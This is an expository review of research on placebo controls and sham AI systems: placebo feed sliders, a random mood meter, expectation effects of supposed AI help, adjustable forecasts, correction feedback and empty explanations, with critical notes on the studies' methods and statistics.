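Hsu and colleagues suspected that their effect was smaller because they had changed too much of the original experiment. They therefore ran two follow-ups with people who used Twitter at least once a month and browsed their own feeds. Including suitable participants from the main experiment, they had 123 people and 177 browsing sessions, since some people tried three versions in turn. One group had a slider with no explanation beyond the word "Popularity", as in the original.

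This time, between 60% and 67% of people who had a slider used it, more than before. But average satisfaction was about the same with the working slider as with no setting. The plausible range excluded a gain of more than 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. As before, only those who used a slider seemed slightly more satisfied.

In these follow-ups, people who had a slider tended to feel more in control even if they never touched it, but they were no more satisfied than people without one. The main experiment did not find that merely having a slider made people feel more in control. The difference may be due to chance, or people may care more about having a slider when the feed is their own.

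Hsu and colleagues suggest that the two groups understood the question differently. People who left the slider alone may have meant that they could have changed the feed, and people who used it that they had changed it. Only the second kind of control seemed to be associated with satisfaction. If so, a rating of "feeling in control" can combine two different experiences. The two statements in this questionnaire were in fact only moderately correlated (0.36).

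### Why the estimates differ

The most likely explanation is that the original slider let people see more posts. The feed showed ten at a time, so people who didn't move the slider saw only those ten. Moving it, even if it was the random one, brought up more. A slider with seven positions would show 70 posts if each position had ten different ones. In the later experiment, the feed kept loading as people scrolled, so a slider added much less.

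On this explanation, part of the original effect arose because the random slider gave people something useful they could not otherwise get, so that part was not a placebo effect. Hsu and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. A simple test would compare the placebo slider with a button labelled "Show ten more posts". If people liked both equally, the promise of control would not have added to the slider's appeal.

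Low use of the slider in the main experiment can't explain the whole difference. If the entire gap of 0.13 points came from the roughly 30% of people who used the slider, their average gain would have been about 0.4 points (0.13 ÷ 0.3), still less than half the original estimate. The follow-ups, where most people used the slider, support the same conclusion.

A technical fault may also have weakened the effect in the main experiment. The server that collected new tweets crashed after six days and nobody noticed for five weeks, so about 90% of participants chose from the same set of ageing tweets. But the effect was just as small for the Twitter users in the follow-ups, who saw their own recent tweets.

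The follow-ups did not repeat the original study exactly either. The slider with the unexplained label did filter by popularity, so no group had the original combination of a vague label and a random result. The statistical model also assumed in advance that large effects were unlikely. This would matter little with 762 people, but it could pull an estimate based on a few dozen slider users towards zero. The original effect could still be real under the original conditions, but the smaller estimate is a better guide to modern feeds, which scroll without end.

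### When a setting promises too much

A placebo control can do harm even if it doesn't make users more satisfied, because people act on what they think it does. Hsu and colleagues describe how Facebook let users share information with "Friends Only" but still passed it to outside apps that those friends used. The company later paid a $5 billion settlement. They also cite an experiment by Brandimarte and colleagues in which people with finer control over how their information was shared disclosed more of it. A setting that makes people feel safe may therefore lead them to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

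The researchers think that placebo controls on social media are rarely ethical, because people use feeds for too many purposes for one deception to suit them all. They allow exceptions, such as a platform ignoring requests for more dieting videos when the user has an eating disorder. Even then, their argument depends on whether the user would endorse the deception if she knew about it.

They also suggest that placebo settings work better when people trust the platform, because trust raises expectations. Trust would then be a cause of feeling in control as well as a possible result of it, but they did not measure trust. They also warn that people who catch a platform misleading them may come to doubt even the settings that work.

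### Pressing play on TikTok

A feed can also change how much control people feel without offering them any settings. On TikTok, videos play automatically and the feed never ends. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, altered both features with a browser extension. Twenty people in their twenties logged into their own accounts and used four versions of the feed for 4 to 12 minutes each. The first was ordinary TikTok. In the second, each video stayed paused until the user tapped it. The third stopped after a fixed number of videos until the user loaded more, and the fourth combined both changes.

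After each session, participants completed an 11-item questionnaire on their sense of agency. Ordinary TikTok scored 4.56 on average. Having to press play raised the score to 5.25, a statistically significant increase. Having to load more videos raised it to only 4.75, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The combined version scored 5.20.

Pressing play let people control when a video started, but it gave them no more influence over which videos TikTok chose and no more insight into why. The increase therefore shows that people can feel more in control of a feed that remains just as opaque. Participants could also see how the four versions differed, so some may have given higher ratings to the versions in which they had more to do, a problem Wen and colleagues warned about in driving experiments.

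Monge Roffarello and De Luca also asked people to estimate how long each session had lasted, as a rough measure of the immediate feeling of agency. People overestimated the time in every version, by an average of 271 seconds with ordinary TikTok, 200 when they had to press play and 187 with both changes. This measure differs from intentional binding and is hard to interpret, because people may overestimate the time if they were bored or watched many unrelated videos. The errors also varied greatly from person to person, and the researchers report no significance test for them.

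Participants preferred the feed that occasionally asked whether they wanted more, although a different version increased their feeling of control the most. They found it annoying to start every video themselves, and one said they opened TikTok to be "carried along". The thesis *Building better settings for online content curation* also concludes that people don't want direct control over everything. Many people would dislike a feed designed only to maximise their feeling of agency.

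### Wanting to see the effect

People say they want evidence that a feed's controls do something. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, interviewed 19 students and young professionals about the recommenders they used. Twelve felt they had little control. Many had tried to "train" an algorithm by liking or avoiding certain posts, but saw unwanted material return after they dismissed it. Participants felt in control when an action produced an immediate, noticeable change. One said that understanding how the algorithm worked had not made them feel in control of it, which contrasts with the Facebook follow-up.

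The researchers then showed them a mock-up of a TikTok-like feed with many new controls. Sliders set how much weight the algorithm should give to a user's age, searches, friends and other data. A coloured icon beside each post showed which kind of data had mattered most, so someone who gave more weight to her past clicks should see more green icons. Another slider, which was among the most popular features, mixed random posts into the feed.

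On a five-point scale, participants rated their control over existing recommenders at 2.77 and their control with the mock-up at 4.51. Ratings of transparency rose from 2.95 to 4.63. These increases are very large, but the comparison favors the mock-up because participants were comparing their general experience of real systems with a demonstration that a researcher had just guided them through. The sliders were also not connected to a working recommender, so participants were rating the control they imagined they would have.

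In the interviews, nine participants said that the clarity and the controls made them feel safer or more empowered. Some trusted the system more just because the controls existed, even if they might never use them or were unsure what they would do. They resemble the Twitter users who felt more in control because of a slider they did not move. Their responses suggest that a company could gain some trust by adding settings that do very little. But participants also said that their trust would depend on how well the system worked in practice. One warned that a platform that promised control and failed to deliver it would frustrate users more than a platform that had promised nothing.

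One participant noticed that, with so many options for adjusting her feed, she thought less about whether the company was selling her data. This is a further risk, because she might have gained real control over what she saw while paying less attention to what the company did with her data, which she could not control.

Wu and colleagues recommend that designers connect each control to a visible result. This would help users, but a visible result does not prove that a control works as described. The placebo slider changed the feed at once, and a recommender's icons could turn green without any change in how it chose items. Users need to see the specific effect that the control is supposed to have. In the experiment by Hsu and colleagues, every tweet displayed its number of likes, so people with the placebo slider could have discovered that it was fake by comparing the likes on a few tweets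 at each end of the scale.

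## The random mood meter: trust in a system whose output means nothing

People with a placebo slider at least saw real tweets, which they could enjoy in any order. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017) showed people a gauge that supposedly measured the mood of their writing but moved at random, so its output had no value. The researchers had already built models that predicted people's moods from diary entries, and they wanted to know how much people's reactions to such a system depend on its accuracy and how much on the way designers present it.

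### A gauge that moved at random

Participants opened a web page with a text box and a gauge called the E-meter. In a caption, the researchers described the gauge as the output of an algorithm that assessed how positive or negative the writing was. They asked each person to choose three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally and write a paragraph about each.

Whenever someone typed a word of more than four letters, the gauge moved up or down at random. It did not react to short words such as "is" and "the", which made it look as if the algorithm responded only to meaningful words. A slight bias in one direction also made the gauge drift slowly up or down as the person wrote. This drift was unrelated to the text, so the gauge could rise steadily even while someone described a sad event.

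Twelve people then rated the E-meter's accuracy from 1 to 7. The median was 5 ("slightly accurate"), and nearly twice as many rated it accurate as inaccurate.

### How belief survived testing

Many people tested the gauge as they wrote. One typed "father" and "trust", saw it rise both times, and concluded that the algorithm counted family and trust as good. Another added positive words to the end of a gloomy text and found it "somewhat impressive" that the gauge did not respond. People could therefore see the gauge as intelligent whether or not it moved.

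Others made excuses for the gauge. "I did not give it enough to work with," one wrote. Another called it somewhat inaccurate because one of the three events had been negative, then decided it was "rather accurate" because the other two had been very positive. Three people wrote as if the algorithm could detect their real mood even when their text didn't express it. One of them thought the text deserved a nearly neutral reading, but added that the week had been emotionally challenging, which would explain the low reading.

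Springer and colleagues attribute these reactions to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes, and to the authority people give to anything presented as intelligent. Both probably contributed, and so did luck, because a gauge that drifts up or down at random will end on the correct side for about half of its users. This seems to have happened for several of the people quoted here, including the one with the gloomy text and the one with two positive events.

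Luck can also explain the successful tests. A random gauge has about a one-in-four chance of rising for both "father" and "trust". If five people each try two words, there is about a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵) that the gauge will move as expected both times for at least one of them. Typing the same word ten times would have been a better test, because a real algorithm should react to it consistently.

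The gauge may even have made some of its readings come true. Springer and colleagues cite research in which false feedback about stress changed how stressful people found a difficult task. A falling gauge could similarly have lowered a writer's mood.

### Accuracy ratings are not trust or control

Twelve people are too few to show how common these reactions are. The researchers tried early versions on four people they knew, changing the system after each one. The other eight were volunteers from a Reddit forum. No comparison group saw the same gauge without hearing about an algorithm, so the experiment can't show how much the presentation mattered.

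Springer and colleagues conclude that users may place "an inordinate amount of trust" in systems that seem intelligent. But they asked users about accuracy, and "slightly accurate" is a weak endorsement. Lee and See's definition of trust hardly applies here, because nobody had to act on the reading or stood to lose anything if it was wrong.

The researchers did not ask about control either. The live display plausibly gave people some sense of control, but this is only an inference. The gauge moved as soon as they typed a longer word, so they did control when it moved, and they could try to push it up or down. In the game by Didion and colleagues, players who pressed the space bar also triggered a random movement, and most said they had not caused it. But those players could tell that they had not chosen the direction, while E-meter users believed that their own words determined the reading.

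The random E-meter experiment apparently still has no direct replication. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, a larger experiment on a related question, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people made-up predictions about their investing, attributed to AI, astrology or personality psychology. In their statistical model, positive predictions attributed to AI were rated about 5.1 out of 7 for validity, and those attributed to astrology were rated 0.66 points lower. People who believed the AI predictions also tended to believe the astrological ones.

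Lee and colleagues conclude that people generally found the AI predictions convincing. However, negative predictions scored about 3.9, just below the middle of the scale and 1.19 points lower than positive ones, so people were convinced mainly by positive predictions. They also had less to check the predictions against than E-meter users, who already knew what mood they were in.

### When the meter worked

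Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, replaced the random numbers with a real algorithm. The algorithm used 600 words, each with a weight learned from 6,249 diary entries whose writers had rated their own moods. Its average error was about 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100. One version showed only the gauge, while the other also highlighted words in green, orange or red, which revealed nearly everything about how the algorithm worked.

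In the first study, 12 students thought aloud as they used the system. One who saw only the gauge suspected "a whole fake fluctuation", which would have been correct for the earlier E-meter. Another thought the gauge was inaccurate until the highlighting showed that the algorithm judged each word separately. The student then understood how the words "best friend" could raise the score of a text about a best friend's arrest. But the highlighting undermined a third student's theory of how the system worked, and that student's complaint became the paper's title.

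The second study tested this pattern with 41 people recruited online, who each used one version. The researchers measured expectation violation as the gap between how positive people thought their writing was and how positive they thought the E-meter had rated it. With the gauge alone, a larger gap was strongly correlated with lower accuracy ratings for the system (−0.90). With highlighting, the correlation was weak and not statistically significant (−0.18).

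The paper's statistical model gives a sense of the size of these effects, although its table seems to have swapped two coefficients, since each fits the other's standard error and p-value. After correcting for this, the predicted accuracy ratings are:

| Gap between the person's rating and the E-meter's | Gauge alone | Gauge and highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Three points | 2.8 | 4.2 |

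Highlighting therefore lowered perceived accuracy when the reading matched people's expectations and raised it when the reading was far off. In the model, these effects bring people's opinions closer together, although Springer and Whittaker call them polarising. Everyone used the same moderately accurate algorithm, but people with only the gauge judged it by whether it got their own text right, while people with highlighting could also see how it handled individual words. One person noticed that it counted "thrilled" as positive in "I was not thrilled". Seeing that error was a good reason to have less confidence in the algorithm, even if the overall reading was correct.

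On this interpretation, transparency may have improved people's calibration. The evidence is limited because only 18 people saw the highlighting and the researchers could not assign the gaps at random. Springer (2019), in *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable*, later found that explanations could also polarise the views of university advisers using a system to predict which students were at risk.

Seventeen of the 41 people said they had changed their writing to influence the gauge. Unlike users of the random version, participants had some control over the gauge, but those who tried to influence it rated the system about as accurate as the others did. The median rating was "accurate", only one step above the random E-meter's, though the two experiments involved different people.

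### Being told that an AI system is helping

Other researchers have tested whether merely believing that an AI system is helping changes how people perform or how well they think they perform. They call this a placebo effect, after medical treatments that help patients only because the patients expect them to. For *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) asked participants to unscramble words.

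In the first experiment, the researchers analysed data from 255 people, who each solved the same 20 puzzles in random order. They told one group that nothing would adjust the difficulty. They falsely told a second group that the puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers, and a third that an AI system would adjust the difficulty by reading their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam.

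People who heard about the error-based system had higher expectations of their own performance than people who were promised no help, and they still rated their performance higher afterwards. The webcam story had no reliable effect on either rating. All three groups solved between 68% and 71% of the puzzles and reported a similar workload.

People could check whether the error-based system gave them an easier puzzle after a mistake, so it should have been the easier one to expose. But the words had three to eight letters, and anyone who failed on a very long one would usually get a shorter one next. The system could therefore seem to work by chance, as the E-meter could.

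In the second experiment, 75 people solved 40 puzzles with the sham webcam system and 40 without it. They expected to get 24.4 right with the system and 21.1 without it, but got about 24 right both times. Their forecast for the sham system was almost exactly right, but they underestimated how well they would do alone. Afterwards, they also rated their performance higher with the system, which suggests that they gave it some credit for their own work. Kosch and colleagues did not ask whose achievement it felt like.

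People who expected a larger benefit from the system also tended to perform better with it (correlation 0.28). Kosch and colleagues take this as partial support for the idea that expectations affect performance. Practice might also explain the correlation, since someone who used the sham system second could have both expected to do better and done better.

### Why a warning did not remove the effect

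Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to create the opposite effect. In the laboratory, 64 people identified letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Electrodes on their fingers supposedly let an AI system adjust the pace to their stress. Half read that the system had improved people's performance and reduced their stress. The others read that it had worsened performance, increased stress, and was unreliable and risky. Everyone did 200 trials with the sham system "active" and 200 with it "inactive".

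Both groups thought the system helped. Their estimates of their score, made before and after the task, averaged 142 out of 200 with the system and 130 without it. They actually answered 90.1% of the trials correctly with the system and 89.4% without it, a gain of only about 1.4 correct answers in 200. They also responded about 7 milliseconds faster with it.

Kloft and colleagues argue that believing in the system helped people take in information faster. However, the gain in speed was about a third of the gain from practice between the first and second halves of the experiment. It was also no smaller among people who later said they had not believed in the system. This is some evidence against the explanation, although they answered after learning of the deception and may have exaggerated their doubts.

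A follow-up with 90 people online suggests that the problem was partly that people had not taken in the warning. Everyone read the negative description, but only half had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Those who did were less optimistic, rating their expected performance with the system at 4.6 on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral, compared with 5.1 for the others. They also no longer expected a higher score with the system, but they still expected to be faster and to do better overall.

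Kloft and colleagues think people's general beliefs about AI outweighed what they read about this system. About half of the 180 reasons people gave expressed trust in AI or described it as a helper. One person expected help because "it will be programmed to do the task, and I am not". People may find it hard to imagine an assistant that makes its user worse at the task.

### Newer tests with a mouse and a chatbot

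More recent evidence suggests that high expectations do not always last once people use the system. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse. They presented it as a normal mouse, as one with predictive AI, and as one that used AI to read signals from the body. To make the story convincing, they staged a minor fault while connecting to the AI service.

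Students' expectations rose from 3.6 out of 7 for the normal mouse to about 5.6 for both supposed AI versions. But their speed, accuracy and workload ratings hardly changed. Usability ratings did not differ reliably, though the version with the body sensor scored lowest.

This is only a partial failure to replicate the earlier results. Kosch's group asked participants afterwards whether they thought they had done better with AI than without it, but von Felten and colleagues did not. In interviews, several students described the mouse with predictive AI as smoother or faster, and none suspected the deception. With only 28 people, the experiment could also have missed small effects.

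In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) let 173 people choose between two chatbots that secretly used the same model. One was labelled with five stars for performance and a poor energy rating, and the other with three stars and a good energy rating. The 68 people who chose the three-star chatbot were less satisfied than the 105 who chose the five-star one (median 5.3 compared with 6.0). They also rated their chatbot's quality slightly lower, but wrote about as many prompts.

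This seems to conflict with Kloft's finding that people ignored a negative description. But Klesel and Messer let people choose their chatbot, and those who chose the efficient one may already have been less enthusiastic about AI. The comparisons also differ, since someone can accept that one chatbot is worse than another and still expect either to be better than no help.

### Finding out that advice is worthless

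In most of these experiments, people never learned how well the system worked. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such information would help. People discussed five two-option questions, on subjects such as physics and probability, with an AI assistant. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for the correct answer always, never or half of the time.

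When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a reliably helpful assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. These figures measure reliance, which the E-meter experiment did not measure. The questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, so people had little knowledge of their own to help them catch a wrong answer.

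The assistant that was right half the time is the closest equivalent to the random E-meter, because on a two-option question its advice is no better than a coin toss. In the first experiment, 44 students saw it argue for the correct answer twice and the wrong one twice, with feedback each time. It was still significantly persuasive on the fifth question, even when it argued for the wrong answer. However, four questions are not much evidence, and a student who had seen two correct answers could reasonably have thought that the assistant's advice was better than chance.

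## Correcting a system that does not learn from the corrections

The students who talked to a sometimes misleading AI assistant could accept or reject its advice but couldn't change it. Many other systems let people correct the output, for example by editing a drafted email before sending it. A correction gives the user actual control over that output, but it gives her control over later outputs only if the system learns from it, and she usually can't see whether it does.

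### Adjusting a forecast

At first, letting people make corrections seemed likely to overcome their distrust. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Most people chose the algorithm over their own judgement before seeing it perform. After seeing it make errors, they were much more likely to choose a human, even if the algorithm had done better.

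Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts. In a university laboratory, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 high school students on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. Everyone learned that a statistical model could make the predictions, with an average error of 17.5 percentiles.

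Participants in three of the four groups had to choose in advance between using the model and relying only on their own judgment. The model was chosen by 32% of those who had to accept its predictions unchanged, 76% of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% of those who could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested smaller adjustments. When people could not change the model's predictions, 47% chose the model. That share was 71% when they could adjust the predictions by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% when the limit was 2. People who could adjust by 2 percentiles moved the predictions by only 1.3 percentiles on average.

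Even perfect adjustments of 2 percentiles would have cut the model's average error only from 17.5 to 15.5 percentiles, and both errors earned the same 20-cent bonus. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome, but not necessarily more of it. This is plausible, although participants may not have worked out how little the adjustments could earn them. The researchers also inferred the wish for control from people's choices, which measure reliance, and did not ask how much control anyone felt.

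Letting people adjust forecasts can make them more willing to use another person's forecasts as well as an algorithm's. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues let people adjust predictions by up to 5 percentiles. This raised the share who chose the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose the forecasts of another, non-expert person from 21% to 41%.

The third experiment came closer to measuring trust. The researchers assigned 818 people a method for making ten predictions and then showed them how well they had done. People who could adjust the model were more satisfied with their method than people who could not, even when adjustments were limited to 10 percentiles, and the limit did not reduce their satisfaction. For the next ten predictions, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unaltered, compared with 12% of the others. Those who had been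 able to adjust the model also had more confidence in it relative to themselves.

However, the people who could not adjust the model had made no predictions of their own in the first round. They had seen the model's errors but not their own, so they could still imagine doing better alone. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the difference.

In the second round, people who used only their own judgement were off by an average of 24.5 percentiles, and people who could adjust the model freely were off by 20.3. Those who could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9, about the same as people who left it alone (18.2). A small amount of control made the model more attractive without making the results noticeably worse.

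### Repeating the forecasting experiment

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found much the same effect with a different task. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time, with a model that was off by 80 bicycles on average. The share who chose to use the model was 51.1% when they could not change its predictions and 73.9% when they could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles. But 50 is a lot compared with an average error of 80, so this experiment does not show that a tiny adjustment is enough.

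Bohlen and colleagues also showed about half the participants charts of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the model's predictions. Of those who saw the charts, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a benefit of up to about 18 percentage points. The charts appeared only once, before the predictions began, and nobody checked whether participants had studied them.

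Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tried to replicate the original result with people recruited through two online platforms and only partly succeeded. They also let some people influence how the model was built. Choosing the type of algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but choosing which facts it considered did not. Control over both the model's design and its predictions worked no better than control over just one. The benefit of adjustment is probably real, but it seems to vary with the participants and the kind of control they get.

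### Drawing boxes around faces

Participants in the forecasting experiments had no reason to think the model would learn from their adjustments. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) studied corrections that supposedly teach the system. They analysed data from 153 people who reviewed 90 photographs in which a system had apparently drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had actually prepared all the boxes, with mistakes in 18 photographs.

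Some participants only marked each result as right or wrong. Others also had to delete false boxes and draw missing ones, and the researchers told them the system would use these corrections to improve between rounds. The people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%.

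The researchers expected corrections to increase trust when the system improved, because people in teams trust a leader more if the leader considers their views. But rising accuracy did not reliably increase trust among people who made corrections. Those who saw accuracy rise did agree more strongly that the system was using their input correctly than those who saw it stay the same. The system used nobody's input, so this looks like an illusion of control, like the one in the task with the "Score" sign.

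The experiment could not show whether trust fell because people made the corrections by hand or because they believed the system was learning, since both were true of the same people. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated the two explanations in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. In their first experiment, 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs, with the system's accuracy fixed at 80%. Some people only marked results as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes. Within each group, some were told that the system would learn from their feedback during 45-second pauses between rounds, and the rest were told that their answers would go to the researchers.

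Telling people that the system was learning made no reliable difference to their trust, their estimates of its accuracy, or how they thought it had changed. They may not have been fully convinced that it was learning. Their agreement that the system correctly used their feedback averaged 4.7 on a seven-point scale, slightly above the midpoint.

By contrast, *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies with 1,167 people, who made more use of algorithms labelled as learning. Such a label may raise people's hopes before they have seen much of the algorithm, whereas participants in the face experiment saw a system that was supposed to learn make six mistakes in every round.

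People who had corrected the boxes by hand took a more negative view of how the system had changed over the three rounds. This was the one statistically significant effect of correcting by hand, and it was small, accounting for about 4% of the variation in answers.

### Whether correcting errors lowered trust

Honeycutt and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2026 paper that giving feedback on objective errors lowered trust and perceived accuracy, "regardless of whether the system accuracy improved in response to their feedback." They also describe both declines in the introduction, when discussing the first experiment. But the detailed results contradict both passages. Correcting boxes by hand had no significant effect on trust or on estimates of accuracy, and the system's accuracy never improved in any of the three new experiments.

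The sentence in the abstract closely matches one in the 2020 abstract, and it accurately describes the 2020 results. The researchers may have carried it over when they expanded the earlier paper.

The result for estimated accuracy was borderline. Honeycutt and colleagues report a p-value of 0.050, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.057. The p-value for perceived change, the only significant result, is just under 0.05. The evidence for the two effects is therefore about equally weak, and neither would be significant after a standard correction for testing several measures.

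The researchers also took the data for two of the 2026 experiment's four groups from 2020, so the experiment is not a fully independent test. Even if the true effect on trust were as large as the 2020 estimate, an experiment with 107 people would miss it about one time in three. Correcting errors may well lower trust, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the 2020 experiment.

### Correcting a system that sorts text

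In the other two experiments from 2026, a system sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and highlighted the five words that most influenced each choice. The analysis included 144 online workers in one experiment and 94 university students in the other. Participants saw three rounds of 15 passages, and the system was again right 80% of the time.

One group only reviewed the results and had no reason to think the system would change. Another corrected wrong classifications and rated the highlighted words. A third did both and also chose better words. The researchers falsely told the last two groups that the system was learning from them.

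Neither kind of feedback reliably affected people's trust, their estimates of the system's accuracy, or how relevant they found the highlighted words. But people in all three groups thought the system became more accurate over time. The online workers had all seen the passages in the same order, so the later passages might have made the system look better. The students also gave higher estimates in the last round than in the first, even though the researchers varied the order of their rounds. In the face experiment, estimates had fallen over the same number of rounds.

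Honeycutt and colleagues attribute these differences to how objective the feedback was. A box either contains a face or it doesn't, so people who correct boxes spend their time on obvious mistakes and remember them. The best five words for identifying a history passage are partly a matter of opinion, so choosing them may feel like shaping the system to match one's own thinking. The researchers suggest that this prevents the loss of trust, and they think it could also explain why people like adjusting forecasts.

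Their results do not fit this explanation very well. People who gave no feedback on the text system also thought it had improved, although they had done nothing to shape it. In the face experiment, estimates also fell among people who only marked boxes as right or wrong. The opposite trends therefore can't be due to people correcting one system and shaping the other.

The text system's mistakes were also objective, since every passage came from either a history book or a computer science book. People who corrected only the classification were fixing clear errors, but their trust in the system was not reliably lower than that of people who gave no feedback. Some of these errors must have looked absurd, because the researchers had deliberately made the system treat "hardware" as a sign of history.

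The highlighted words may explain more than the subjective feedback does. They showed people why the system had made a mistake, which a box around a tree does not. In the later E-meter experiment, highlighting similarly made people more forgiving of readings far from what they expected. Correcting the text system also took less work, because it made three mistakes per round instead of six, and choosing another category is easier than redrawing a box.

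Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity within a single experiment, and that only the text system gave something like an explanation. A better test would show everyone the same photographs, with some people correcting boxes around faces and others correcting boxes around whatever the system marked as the most interesting part of the picture. If objectivity is what matters, only the people correcting boxes around faces should lose trust.

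### Why adjusting and correcting have different effects

If correcting a system does lower trust, this need not conflict with Dietvorst's results. Someone adjusting a forecast doesn't yet know the right answer and can believe she is improving a reasonable guess, whereas someone reviewing detected faces who deletes a box around a tree knows the system was wrong. The forecaster also had a financial interest in the result and could leave a prediction alone, while the reviewer had to fix every error and gained nothing from a better box.

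Another difference is that Dietvorst mainly measured whether people chose to use a model, while Honeycutt mainly measured their opinion of a system they had to use. A writer may rely on a spelling checker only because she can reject its suggestions, yet trust it less each time she has to reject a wrong one.

Many AI assistants have a thumbs-down button, which lets users object to an answer but doesn't fix it. Whether pressing it makes users feel in control probably depends on what they think will happen next. Honeycutt and colleagues cite work by Stumpf and colleagues in which people who felt that a system ignored their feedback became more frustrated than if they could give none. Honeycutt's participants did not seem to react this way, since those who heard that the system was learning did not trust it reliably less than the others. But they used it for only about 11 minutes and had no stake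 in whether it improved.

### Giving up the final say for a better result

In the forecasting experiments, people could adjust the model without giving anything up. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) examined how much people value control when they may have to accept a worse result to keep it. Its three experiments included 631 people. The abstract gives a total of 841, which is 210 more and may include another experiment that the paper does not report.

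Participants compared an algorithm with a human expert. Each either gave advice and left the final decision to the participant, or made the decision for them. Each was also expected to produce a better or worse result. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

In the first experiment, people imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income. Raising the algorithm's expected profit from 3% to 21% increased the average rating from 2.6 to 5.0, while giving participants the final say increased it only from 3.5 to 4.0. In the second experiment, people received a real pound to invest. Expected profit still had a large effect, but having the final say made no reliable difference.

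In the third experiment, an imaginary dating service chose a partner for the participant. Control mattered slightly more than accuracy here. Having the final say over the algorithm's choice raised the average rating from 2.7 to 4.4, while improving the algorithm's accuracy from 75% to 95% raised it from 2.9 to 4.2.

Schaap and colleagues conclude that people weigh control against benefits, and that the balance depends on the situation. This is plausible, since most people would probably mind a stranger choosing their date more than their shares. However, the benefits in the experiments were not comparable. A profit of 21% is seven times as large as one of 3%, while an accuracy of 95% is only about a quarter higher than one of 75%. Control may have mattered more in dating partly because the difference in results was smaller. To compare the two situations fairly, researchers would need to measure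 how much profit or accuracy people would give up to keep the final say.

People in the experiment with real money also had little reason to want control. The pound was a gift from the researchers, and the investment lasted only a few minutes. Someone investing her savings might insist on approving each purchase, even if the algorithm would probably earn more without her.

Schaap's participants showed little general dislike of algorithms. They had no significant preference between the human and the algorithm when investing, and only a slight preference for the human in dating. *Not So Averse After All* (Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz, 2025) likewise found very limited aversion in two forecasting experiments. But Schaap's participants chose based on promised results and had not seen either adviser make a mistake. Dietvorst's earlier work suggests that seeing mistakes might have made them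 less willing to leave the decision to the algorithm.

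## Empty explanations and explanations of wrong outputs

Someone who has never caught a system making a mistake has to judge it partly by how it presents itself, and many systems give reasons for their recommendations. Reasons can persuade people even when they contain no information. Ellen Langer, who also named the illusion of control, tested this with Blank and Chanowitz in an experiment published in 1978. A researcher approached people who were about to use a library copier and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies").

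When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, 93% after the empty reason and 94% after the real one. These percentages fit groups of about 15 people, with one person refusing in each group that heard a reason. Langer and her colleagues thought that people consider the content of a reason only if something prompts them to, such as a larger favour.

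### A salad nobody wanted

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested whether software can also win people over with empty reasons, which they call placebic explanations. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose a few kilograms and liked salad least. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones and ten saw real ones. When the app asked for the mother's details, the empty explanation was "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The real one was that "the algorithm calculates the need for calories and nutritional values" and draws up a plan to match.

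Afterwards, 2 of the 10 people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with 9 of those who saw empty explanations and 10 of those who saw real ones. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Four people in each group that saw explanations chose it, and no one in the group without explanations did.

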